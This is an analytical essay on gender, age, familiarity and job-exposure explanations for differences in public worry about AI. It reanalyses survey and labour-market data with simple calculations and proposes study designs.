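Economists long agreed that women are more risk-averse than men. *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, an evidence review from IZA World of Labor, concludes that recent work has challenged this view. The differences appear to be smaller than researchers had thought, and they vary with how risk aversion is measured.

The economist Julie Nelson is among the best-known critics. In *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?* (2015), she reanalysed published studies and asked how far men's and women's answers overlapped. An average difference can be statistically significant even though most men and women are alike. If answers follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both sexes, the overlap is

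overlap = 2 × Φ(−*d*/2)

where *d* is the difference between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A meta-analysis of 150 studies of risk-taking by James Byrnes and colleagues (1999) found an average difference of about 0.13, which implies an overlap of 95%. Even a difference of 0.5 implies an overlap of 80%. Nelson argued that the phrase "women are more risk-averse" encourages people to treat a small average difference as a trait of women in general. She also argued that researchers who expected a difference had given too much attention to results that confirmed it.

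Whether a study finds a gender difference in risk attitudes also depends on the task. In *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (2016), Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto gathered data on about 7,000 people from 54 studies that used the same test, in which people make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery as the probability of the higher prize rises. Fewer than 10% of the studies found a gender difference, and the difference in the combined data was very small. Tests were more likely to show a difference if they had a completely safe option and fixed probabilities. Magistro's team used a question with both features, a choice between $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Women's answers to it may reflect a preference for certainty more than a dislike of risk in general.

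Some of the difference may come from guessing. Petrova (2026), in *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing*, describes a large study of children in which the gap between boys and girls vanished once economists allowed for guesses and mistakes. For example, if 20% of both sexes truly preferred a gamble, but 30% of boys and 10% of girls chose at random, then 29% of boys (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50) and 23% of girls (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) would pick the gamble. That 6-point gap would come entirely from guessing. Children probably guess more than adults do, so the result may not apply to adult surveys.

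There are two good replies to the critics. First, in *Strong Evidence for Gender Differences in Risk Taking* (2012), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy collected 15 sets of experiments that used the same investment game and found that women consistently invested less in the risky option. Most of these experiments had other purposes, so the result is unlikely to come from researchers searching for gender differences. Second, answers to a single gamble are unreliable, which makes real differences look smaller. If half the variation in a measure is random noise, a true difference of 0.18 standard deviations will appear as 0.13.

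For AI, the question is whether a small difference in risk aversion is enough to explain a gap that is itself small. If risk aversion is related to worry about AI in the same way among men and women, the part of the gap that it explains, in standard deviations, is roughly

difference in risk aversion × correlation between risk aversion and worry about AI

Suppose women are more risk-averse than men by 0.13 standard deviations, and risk aversion has a correlation of 0.3 with seeing AI as risky, which would be high for survey answers of this kind. Risk aversion then explains 0.04 standard deviations of the gender gap in views of AI, less than a quarter of the 0.18 in Magistro's study. If the difference in risk aversion is 0.18, the correlation would have to be perfect to explain the whole gap. If the difference is 0.5, a correlation of 0.36 would be enough. Risk aversion can therefore be a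 main cause of the gap only if men and women differ in it much more than they do in most studies, or if it affects women's views of AI more than men's. The gap among people who chose the guaranteed money could reflect such a stronger effect, but that would not explain why the same caution matters more for women.

### Disliking a gamble and judging a hazard dangerous

Dawson (2023), in *Gender differences in optimism, loss aversion and attitudes towards risk*, treats a person's assessment of a risk as a combination of how probable a bad outcome seems and how painful it would be. Women might be more cautious than men because bad outcomes seem more probable to them, or because they would find those outcomes more painful. They might also expect less benefit than men do, which would make the same risk less worth taking.

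In *A domain-specific risk-attitude scale* (2002), Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz asked people how likely they were to do various risky things, how risky each one seemed and how much they expected to gain from it. Women were less willing than men to take financial, health, recreational and ethical risks, but not social ones, such as disagreeing with a friend. Men and women differed mainly in how risky and how rewarding they thought the activities were, rather than in how willing they were to take a risk they saw as equally large. Much of what looks like women's dislike of risk may therefore be a different judgement of what is likely to happen.

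An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that women's reluctance to use generative AI reflects "risk awareness" rather than "risk aversion". It cites evidence that women experience more abuse and harassment through technology than men and are more concerned about how AI handles their data. Such experiences could well make women judge AI more dangerous. But the article assumes that women see the risk more accurately than men, and a gap in perceived risk would also exist if women overestimated the danger or men underestimated it.

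A survey provides direct evidence that men and women hold different beliefs about what AI will do. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 6,056 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's panel, also held in November 2023 and apparently in the same round of interviews. After watching a short video about ChatGPT, respondents said how a company's use of generative AI would affect its profits, prices, product quality, workers' skills, wages and hiring. A statistical model sorted them into four groups by their patterns of answers. The largest group, with 37.5% of respondents, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and make products worse and more expensive. Women were more likely than men to be in this group. Men were more likely to be in the second largest (33.5%), which expected AI to make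 workers better at their jobs. The 17% who mostly answered "don't know" were more likely to be older women with little education and low incomes.

A woman who expects AI to replace workers can oppose it without being risk-averse, because she may see a likely bad outcome rather than a gamble. Women's more pessimistic predictions in Quinnipiac University's March poll also fit this possibility, although a general dislike of AI may cause that pessimism.

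Risk aversion has a clearer role in questions about policy. Suppose two people both think advanced AI has a 95% chance of curing many diseases and a 5% chance of ending the human race. The more risk-averse of the two will be more willing to give up the cures to avoid the danger. If women are more risk-averse than men, they should be more willing to halt development even when both sexes expect the same outcomes. The AI Policy Institute's results partly support this. Women favoured a temporary ban more than men did, but only when the alternative was no regulation.

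### Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

If general sensitivity to risk explains the gender gap on AI, women should also be more concerned than men that nuclear weapons, a pandemic or an asteroid will end the human race. YouGov asked about nine threats in its April 2023 poll but gave no results for them by gender.

The poll suggests that some people are more sensitive than others to extinction threats of all kinds. One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats, and 17% were not concerned about any. If concern about each threat were independent of concern about the others, fewer than one person in a thousand would be concerned about all nine, and about three in a thousand would be concerned about none. People who worry about one threat therefore tend to worry about others. A few respondents may have given the same answer to every question without thinking,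 but it is unlikely that more than a quarter of the sample did so. It is not known whether women are overrepresented among the people who worry about all nine threats.

There is good evidence that women see pandemics as more serious than men do, but not that they are more concerned about pandemics causing extinction. Vincenzo Galasso and colleagues surveyed people in eight rich countries for *Gender differences in COVID-19 attitudes and behavior* (2020). In March 2020, 59% of women and 49% of men considered COVID-19 a very serious health problem, and in April 40% of women and 33% of men did. Women's odds of giving this answer were about 1.5 times men's in March and 1.3 times in April. In Quinnipiac's poll, women's odds of being very concerned about AI were about 1.7 times men's. These ratios are similar enough to support the idea of a general sensitivity to risk. Personal danger cannot explain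 the gap on COVID-19, because men were more likely to die of it.

The evidence on nuclear risks is mostly about power stations and waste. Debra Davidson and William Freudenburg reviewed research on environmental hazards in *Gender and Environmental Risk Concerns* (1996) and found that women were more concerned than men in most studies of nuclear power and other technologies that threaten the health of people nearby. The differences were less consistent for environmental problems in general. Extinction is not a local danger, so this research gives no firm reason to expect a gender gap in concern about nuclear war, and even less reason to expect one about asteroids.

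Asteroids would be a particularly useful comparison because no company builds them and no regulator is responsible for their safety. If women were more concerned than men about both asteroids and AI, distrust of institutions could hardly be the reason, and a general sensitivity to danger would be more plausible. If the gap appeared only for AI, nuclear weapons and other things people make, trust and power would be better explanations, as Flynn, Slovic and Mertz suggested.

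The closest evidence on AI itself comes from *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, which reports how 1,151 people scored on nine kinds of anxiety and other attitudes to AI. Women scored higher than men on fear of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95), a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations. Men scored higher on anxiety about interacting with AI (2.91 against 2.70) and about losing jobs to it (2.95 against 2.83). Of these three gaps, only the one on interaction would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. A general sensitivity to risk does not predict higher scores for men on any of these measures. In 2023, Rethink Priorities reported no gender gap on extinction risk.

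A survey could test the hypothesis quite cheaply. It would ask about extinction from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids in random order, with separate questions on likelihood and concern, and then present several gambles. With a design effect of 1.65, about 2,500 respondents would give a margin of error of 0.1 standard deviations on each gender gap. That is enough to detect a gap on asteroids as large as the one Magistro's team found on AI, but comparing the sizes of two gaps might take more respondents.

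## Explanation two: familiarity with the technology

People may fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. This can help explain a gap between two groups only if people who use or understand AI less worry more about it, and the more worried group is less familiar with it. As with party and income, the part of the gap that familiarity explains is roughly the difference in familiarity between the groups multiplied by the difference in worry between familiar and unfamiliar people.

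Familiarity with AI can mean using it or knowing about it, and people can do either without the other. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may never have heard an argument that AI could cause human extinction.

### Expected harm

The Annenberg Public Policy Center sorted respondents to its summer 2026 survey by how often they had used AI in the past month. Non-users had not used it, light users had used it once or a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

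| Expect a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users on the United States has a margin of error of about 10 points. There is no gap on jobs or privacy, and too few people expect harm in those areas for a ceiling effect to explain its absence. Perhaps using a chatbot teaches people whether it helps them learn, but not what it will do to employment or what companies do with their data.

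Non-users hold the same views more strongly than heavy users. On jobs, 41% of non-users expect a "very negative" effect, compared with 26% of heavy users. On privacy, the shares are 51% and 39%. Both gaps are slightly larger than their margins of error.

People who use AI often were also less likely to expect harm in a June 2025 YouGov survey of an opt-in panel. Of those who used AI at least weekly, 27% expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all respondents. Weekly users made up 32% of the sample, so about 56% of everyone else must have expected a negative effect.

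Knowing about AI seems to matter less than using it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to harm society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. The gap was larger for expecting a positive effect, at 20% of those who had heard a lot and 13% of those who had heard a little. Among the 127 respondents who had heard nothing about AI, only 25% expected harm, but half were not sure.

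A German survey found a weak relation between familiarity with AI and perceived risk. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people to rate the likelihood, risk and benefit of brief statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71. People who scored higher on "AI readiness", a self-rated measure of understanding AI and feeling able to use it, saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). They also thought the statements slightly more likely to come true.

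Women in that survey reported less AI readiness than men, with a correlation of 0.16. Multiplying this by the 0.18 correlation between readiness and perceived risk gives 0.03, so the difference in readiness should make women see more risk than men by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Brauner and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in perceived risk.

### Extinction

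Concern about extinction, by contrast, has been higher among people who use AI more. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the poll included 200 frequent users and 300 non-users, the gap is 26 ± 11 points.

Age could account for part of the difference in concern between frequent users and non-users, because young people were much more concerned in that poll than over-65s. Suppose the share of under-30s were 30 percentage points higher among frequent users than among non-users, and the share of over-65s 30 points lower. The 30-point age gap in concern would then make concern 9 points higher among frequent users (0.30 × 30), about a third of the difference. A tendency to agree with everything is a less plausible explanation, since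 70% of frequent users and 69% of non-users were concerned about nuclear weapons.

A later poll found a similar result for knowledge. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports that in late 2024 YouGov asked 1,110 adults about extinction. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. If a tenth of the sample claimed to know that much, the share concerned would be about 14 points higher among them than among everyone else, with a margin of error of 13 points. Self-rated knowledge is also partly a measure of confidence, so these people may not have known more than others.

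People who find AI useful can still worry about extinction, and finding it useful may make them worry more. Someone impressed by what chatbots can do may find the idea of AI wiping out humanity less absurd than someone who thinks chatbots are a gimmick. The German result on likelihood fits this, though the correlation was only 0.09 and few of the statements were about catastrophes.

Learning the arguments for extinction risk may have a different effect from using a chatbot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people answered a poll before and after a lecture event at Harvard University.

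In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees' mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. But the study had no control group, and people who go to such an event are unusual. More than half of these attendees put the risk at 40% or higher before it began.

The closest 2026 figure is for people who have worked in the technology industry. In a YouGov survey held in February and March, 43% of them were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. If 15% of respondents had worked in the industry, as in YouGov's April poll, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. People who had worked in the industry were less often unsure. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 46% of those who had worked in the industry were concerned, compared with 48% overall.

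The 2026 data show no gap like the one in 2023, but the measures differ too much to conclude that it has closed. Working in technology is not the same as using AI, and the question did not name AI. The people who use AI have also changed. According to Pew Research Center, 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, and 44% use it now. The frequent users of 2023 were early enthusiasts, and today's frequent users may think differently about extinction.

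### Do groups that use AI more worry less?

The familiarity hypothesis fails most clearly on age. In Pew's February survey, 66% of under-30s and 23% of over-65s used chatbots. In Annenberg's survey, users were on average about 19 points less likely than non-users to expect harm. If use alone mattered, the 43-point gap in use would make young adults about 8 points less likely than over-65s to expect AI to harm society (0.43 × 19), but they were 13 points more likely.

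The hypothesis fits the income data better. People with high incomes were more likely than those with low incomes to use chatbots (66% versus 41%) and less likely to expect harm to society (33% versus 40%). Asian Americans used chatbots most (70%) and were least likely to expect harm (24%), even after Pew took account of gender, age, income and education. But people with high incomes have other reasons for optimism, such as savings to fall back on if they lose their jobs.

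General concern about AI rose among Americans even as they became more familiar with it. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by age, because bad news about AI could have hidden a calming effect of familiarity.

The recent spread of chatbots provides something like a natural test of whether familiarity explains the gap between men and women. Park reports that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024, and that 50% of men and 47% of women used one in 2026. The remaining difference is within the survey's 3-point margin of error, and the same share of men and women, 44%, use ChatGPT. Women were still more likely than men to expect harm and less likely to expect good. The 2026 interviews took place in February, although Pew published the analysis again in October.

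This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that women are more negative because fewer of them have tried a chatbot. Frequent use could still matter, since 27% of men and 20% of women use chatbots daily, but that difference is too small to explain much. Even if daily users were 25 points less likely than everyone else to expect harm, the same gap as between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users, the difference in daily use would account for less than 2 of the 7 points between women and men (0.07 × 25). It could account for all 7 only if every non-daily user expected harm and no daily user did.

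Differences in knowledge explain even less of the gap in expected harm. In the same survey, 55% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI. People who had heard a lot and people who had heard a little differed by only 2 points in expected harm, so the 14-point difference in knowledge would account for about 0.3 points of the gender gap. For positive expectations, the same calculation accounts for 1 point of the 11-point gap.

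The benefit people get from chatbots may matter more than how often they use them. Among all adults, 35% of men and 25% of women say chatbots help their productivity. Dividing these figures by the shares of men and women who use chatbots gives about 70% of male users and 53% of female users. Women may use chatbots for tasks where the tools help less, or people who already dislike AI may give it less credit.

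The test is also limited because attitudes may take longer to change than habits, so the attitude gap could still shrink. Pew also changed its question on use between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. A stricter test would use the same questions in both years and compare how much the attitude gap and the use gap had each changed since 2024.

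### Worry as a cause of low use

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) reverse the hypothesis. They argue that women use generative AI less partly because they worry more about its effects on society, and that this caution may be reasonable. If they are right, training women to use AI would not by itself close the gap in use.

The data come from a British government survey of public attitudes to data and AI, which interviewed 4,225 adults in 2023 and 4,947 different adults in 2024. Frequent users are people who use generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. For each AI risk listed, the table shows what share of the people who named it in 2024 were frequent users.

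| Risk named | Women | Men | Gap (men minus women) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 | 4,927 |
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 | 490 |
| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 | 1,205 |
| Climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 | 426 |
| Job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 | 1,864 |
| Loss of human agency | 10.6% | 15.9% | 5.3 | 1,400 |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 | 1,402 |

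The article's main text gives slightly different figures, including a gap of 16.8 points for mental health, but the pattern is the same. Stephany and Duszynski take the wide gaps as a sign that worry holds women back more than men.

The mental health figures do not support this argument well. Women who worry about mental health use AI about as much as other women. The gap is wide because men with the same worry use it much more than other men. Men and women who worry about climate both use AI more than average. Privacy fits the argument best, since women who worry about it use AI less than other women, while men who worry about it do not use AI less than other men. Men and women who worry about job losses or loss of human agency both use AI less, and the gap hardly changes.

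The largest gap in the article, 45.7 points, is among people who worry about mental health and rate their knowledge of AI highly. If people with this worry are as likely as others to say they can explain AI in detail, the group has only about 75 members, and the margin of error is about 20 points. The gap is also the largest among many such combinations, so chance has probably exaggerated it.

In the second part of the study, Stephany and Duszynski combined four worries (mental health, climate, privacy and jobs) into an index and used random forests to predict who was a frequent user. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits people by traits such as education. They trained a separate model for men and women in each of three age bands. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the index was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men.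 It ranked first for both sexes in the middle band, and first for women and second for men among people over 50.

These rankings show how much a model relies on a trait, but not whether the trait goes with more or less use. A worry that goes with more use, such as worry about climate, can raise the importance of the index as much as a worry that goes with less use. The models were also only moderately accurate. Given one frequent user and one other person, they would correctly pick out the frequent user between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

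The third part matched people from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 respondent used AI more in 34% of the pairs where she was also more optimistic about its effect on society, and in 14% of the other pairs. For young men the shares were 38% and 22%. Only the women's difference was statistically significant, but at 20 points it is only slightly larger than the men's 16, so this is weak evidence that optimism matters more for women's use. Because each pair consists of two different people, the comparison shows that more optimistic people use AI more, but not that anyone started using it after becoming more optimistic.

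Stephany and Duszynski say that their results are not causal. Their argument is still plausible, and it would explain why people who expect more harm use AI less, even if using AI does not reduce their worry.

### Which comes first

In Annenberg's survey, 54% of non-users expect AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. About 29% of people who expect harm never use AI, compared with 16% of everyone else, and about 25% are heavy users, compared with 40%. The same answers could mean that using AI reassures people or that worry puts them off using it.

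The reasons non-users give favour the second reading. Pew Research Center found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use them was a major reason. But people may come up with reasons for a habit after the fact. A third factor, such as a job in which AI is helpful or a general liking for new gadgets, could also produce both attitudes and use.

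Using AI can also make people worry. Men who use AI heavily may have noticed effects on their own mental health, which would explain their high use in the British table.

A panel that follows the same people can help to separate these possibilities. With two rounds of interviews, a researcher can estimate

later worry = *a* + *b* × earlier worry + *c* × earlier use

later use = *d* + *e* × earlier use + *f* × earlier worry

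If using AI reassures people, *c* should be negative, meaning that among people who were equally worried at first, those who used AI more should be less worried later. If worry makes people use AI less, *f* should be negative. Both effects can occur at once. Annenberg has the data to test this because it interviewed largely the same people twice in 2026, but its report gives only the correlations between people's first and second answers, which were 0.66 for use and 0.64 for expected impact.

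Between those surveys, the share of non-users who expected harm rose from 46% to 54%, while the share among heavy users fell from 34% to 29%. The 8-point rise has a margin of error of 12 points, so it may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, worried people who gave up AI could have produced it by moving from one group to the other, without anyone changing their mind. Non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults over the same period.

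*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed a smaller panel of 114 people for more than a year. It shows why a panel study needs a comparison group.

 

Over three interviews, the participants in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) came to describe themselves as more dependent on AI, while their average score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Using AI may have reassured them, but their positive attitudes also fell, from 3.84 to 3.65, so they may just have lost interest in the subject. Negative attitudes had risen to 3.54 at the second interview, so a study that ended there would have found a slight rise instead of a fall.

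Randomising access to AI would give stronger evidence, because who uses it would then depend on chance rather than attitude. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) comes close to this design. It compares students who had AI assistance in two courses with a control group, and measures the perceived risks of AI in education before and after. Concern that AI reduces contact between people changed little in either group. This result covers only one worry among students, so it is weak evidence of how the wider public would react.

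*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. The kind of conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, the trial cannot settle whether heavier use caused people's problems or resulted from them.

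To test the familiarity hypothesis, researchers could offer a random half of a group of non-users a free subscription and some training, then ask everyone about AI a few months later. They would have to compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, because people who accept are probably less worried to begin with. Including the people who declined would dilute the effect. If 40% accepted and regular use made them 10 percentage points less likely to expect harm, the difference between the halves would be only 4 points. With about 1,200 people in each half, the margin of error would also be 4 points, so detecting the effect reliably would take about 2,400 in each half. The interviews should also cover extinction, since use might make people more hopeful about their own lives but more worried about humanity's survival.

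## Explanation three: exposure at work

AI threatens some people's jobs more than others'. If this explains the gaps, groups with more occupational exposure, meaning AI could do or change more of their job tasks, should rate AI as riskier. This would require exposed workers to notice the threat, and their worry about their jobs to affect how they see AI in general. There is fairly good evidence that exposed workers notice the threat, but much less that worry about their jobs affects their broader view of AI.

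### How researchers score jobs

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, publishes a widely used index of exposure. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) scored the tasks in each occupation for the current version, described in *Generative AI and jobs*. They surveyed workers in Poland, had experts review the scores, and used AI models to predict scores for other tasks. The scores place each exposed occupation in one of four levels, depending on how easily AI could automate its tasks.

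*Generative AI and Jobs* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of workers worldwide have some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the highest exposure category. Women are more likely than men to be in that category.

| Share of jobs in the highest category | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| High-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% |

The worldwide figures come from UN News (2025) and those for high-income countries from Fortune (2025). The gap exists mainly because women do more of the clerical and administrative work, such as data entry, formatting documents and scheduling. In a March 2026 brief, the ILO found women more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it analysed (Manila Bulletin, *ILO*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) adds that female-dominated occupations are almost twice as likely to be exposed as male-dominated ones.

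Exposure also tends to rise with education and salary, according to a British analysis by Bouke Klein Teeselink that King's College London cites. This is compatible with the ILO's emphasis on clerical work, much of which does not require a degree, because the highest exposure category is small and many professional jobs are exposed to a lesser extent.

An exposure score measures how much of a person's job AI could do, not whether that person would gain from it. An accountant and a bookkeeper may both have tasks that AI can do, but the accountant may use the time saved to take on more clients while the bookkeeper loses work.

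### Exposure and felt threat

How threatened workers feel roughly matches their jobs' exposure scores. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. In it, 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years.

Some of that gap may reflect differences between countries. The Indian sample was 84% white-collar, compared with 65% to 71% in the other countries, and Indians were more concerned about automation. Those shares imply that Indians make up roughly 29% of the white-collar group and 15% of the manual and service group. If Indians were 20 points more likely than others to feel threatened, this would account for about 3 of the gap's 11 points. Quinnipiac University's March telephone poll avoids this problem because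 it covered only the United States. In it, 32% of white-collar workers and 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete. Assuming the two groups were equally large, the gap is 10 ± 8 points.

People still seem to think their own job is safer than other people's. In the same poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. Among British workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses and 38% about AI replacing them. The British public typically guessed that 35% of workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70%.

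*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, found that education and political ideology were the most consistent predictors of fear of job loss. Ideology is a poor guide to the tasks a person does at work, so a group that fears job loss does not necessarily do work that is exposed to AI.

### Women's jobs and women's concern

In the Quinnipiac poll, 39% of employed women and 23% of employed men were concerned about their own job, which fits women's greater exposure. In a conference abstract, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues also say women are more likely than men to emphasise economic risks such as job displacement. CBS News found that men and women were equally likely to expect fewer jobs in the country, but this does not rule out the exposure explanation, because people who expect the same number of job losses can disagree about whether their own job will be among them.

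However, the difference in exposure is too small to explain much of the 12-point gender gap in the share of that poll's respondents who were very concerned about AI. In high-income countries, women are 6 percentage points more likely than men to have a job in the highest exposure category. Even if people in those jobs were 40 points more likely than others to be very concerned about AI, this difference in jobs would produce a gender gap of only 2.4 points among workers (0.06 × 40).

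Using felt threat instead of exposure scores gives a similar answer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 58% of women and 68% of men had jobs, so the workers who were concerned about their own job made up

women: 0.58 × 39 = 23% of all women

men: 0.68 × 23 = 16% of all men

If these people were 40 points more likely than everyone else to be very concerned about AI, the 7-point difference would account for about 3 of the 12 points. Even that estimate assumes that worry about work causes the general concern, but a woman who distrusts AI for other reasons may also be quicker to think it threatens her job.

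If exposure to AI at work explains the gender gap, men and women who are equally exposed should have similar views. In Britain, 41% of male and 39% of female workers say that AI can already do at least some of their daily work as well as they can, yet women there are more negative about AI. This measure is rough, since it groups people whose whole jobs AI could do with people who could give it only a few small tasks. But Magistro's study also counts against this explanation, because it found a gender gap whether AI threatened people's jobs or complemented them.

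### Young workers and retired people

In its February and March 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how worried they were that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. The last column of the table leaves out respondents who answered that they were not working.

| Age | Worried, all adults | Not working | Worried, workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 13% | 33% |
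| 30–49 | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% | 31% |

Among all adults, people aged 30 to 49 are 36 points more likely to be worried than people aged 65 and over. Among workers the gap is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points because the survey included only about 75 workers over 65. At least half of the apparent age gap is therefore due to retirement. Older people who still work may be about as worried as their younger colleagues. In the Quinnipiac poll, 35% of employed baby boomers and 34% of employed millennials (born between 1981 and 1996) were concerned about their own jobs.

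Worry about losing their own jobs cannot explain why so many older people are concerned about AI. In Pew's June survey, 59% of over-65s were more concerned than excited. If 8% of over-65s worry about losing work, then at least 51% are more concerned than excited but don't have that worry. Many have other reasons for concern. In Annenberg's summer survey, 64% of over-65s expected AI to harm privacy and 57% expected it to harm children's safety online. Retired people can also worry about other people's jobs, including their children's, and half of over-65s expected AI to harm employment.

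Young adults are pessimistic about the job market but not especially worried about their current jobs. In Annenberg's surveys, 69% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, more than in any other age group, but young workers were 15 ± 10 points less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to worry about their own work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of the youngest generation expected fewer job opportunities, but only 26% of workers in that generation were concerned about their own job. Questions about losing a current job don't measure whether people worry about finding their next one. For example, a student who works in a bar at weekends may be sure of keeping that job but doubt that they will find a first job in accounting or law.

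King's College London instead asked workers whether AI would force them to retrain for another career in their lifetime. Among those aged 16 to 29, 44% thought this likely, compared with 36% of those aged 30 to 44 and 16% of those aged 45 to 64. Younger workers have more working years ahead of them, so they would give this answer more often even if they felt no more threatened in any given year.

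Young adults' expectations about jobs have worsened along with their view of AI. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 16 points. If people who expect fewer jobs were 40 points more likely than others to be concerned, the 12-point rise in that expectation would account for about 5 of the 16 points. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while concern fell by 9 points. Expectations about jobs may have contributed to the rise in concern among the young, but they do not determine how people feel about AI.

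Evidence on whether AI is already reducing young people's employment is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Klein Teeselink also found lower hiring since 2022 in exposed British firms and occupations, mainly for junior positions. A British government review concluded that it is too early to say whether AI caused the decline in vacancies. Young people's pessimism about the job market has some basis, though it may be due as much to a weak economy as to AI.

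British university students do not fit the hypothesis well. They were more likely than the general public to expect AI to replace over a quarter of entry-level roles within three years (62% against 44%), and many of them will soon apply for such roles. Yet 43% of students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public.

### Graduates who are both worried and hopeful

In Britain, graduate workers were more likely than other workers to worry about AI replacing their job (45% against 34%), but also more likely to be excited about it making their job easier or more interesting (41% against 28%). The gap in worry is 11 ± 7 points at a design effect of 1.7. Graduates' greater excitement suggests that exposure does not simply make people negative about AI. "Graduates" here includes people with some higher qualifications below a degree.

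In the United States, graduates are also both more concerned and more excited about AI than other people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of graduates were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 77% of others, and 43% were at least somewhat excited, compared with 31% of others. If 500 of the respondents were graduates, the margins of error on these gaps are about 5 and 7 points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

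Graduates may be more hopeful because they already benefit from AI at work. Half of American graduates with jobs use AI for their work, compared with 22% of workers without degrees. Among British workers who use AI, 37% of graduates and 27% of non-graduates say it makes them better at their job. King's College London also asked what workers would do with the time if AI took over the routine parts of their job, with choices such as learning new skills or doing more meaningful work. Among non-graduates, 35% said none of these, twice the share among graduates.

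The Quinnipiac poll, unlike the British survey, found no education gap in concern about one's own job (30% of both graduates and non-graduates were concerned). American non-graduates were more likely than graduates to be very concerned (12% against 7%), but also to be not concerned at all (53% against 41%). Many non-graduates work with their hands, which might explain why more of them were unconcerned. The very concerned may include clerical workers, but the published results don't break down occupations in enough detail to check.

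### From job worry to extinction concern

People who feel that AI threatens their job tend to be more negative about AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites an international survey that found this pattern. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined Americans' answers on eight possible concerns about AI into one scale. The items included a threat to the respondent's job, an AI doctor recommending cancer treatment, and scam calls generated by AI. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, a measure of how closely the answers go together. For eight items, that implies an average correlation *r* of about 0.46, since

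0.87 = 8*r* / (1 + 7*r*)

People who worried about one of these problems therefore tended to worry about others. Fear for their jobs might have made them worry about other problems with AI, but a general distrust of AI would produce the same pattern.

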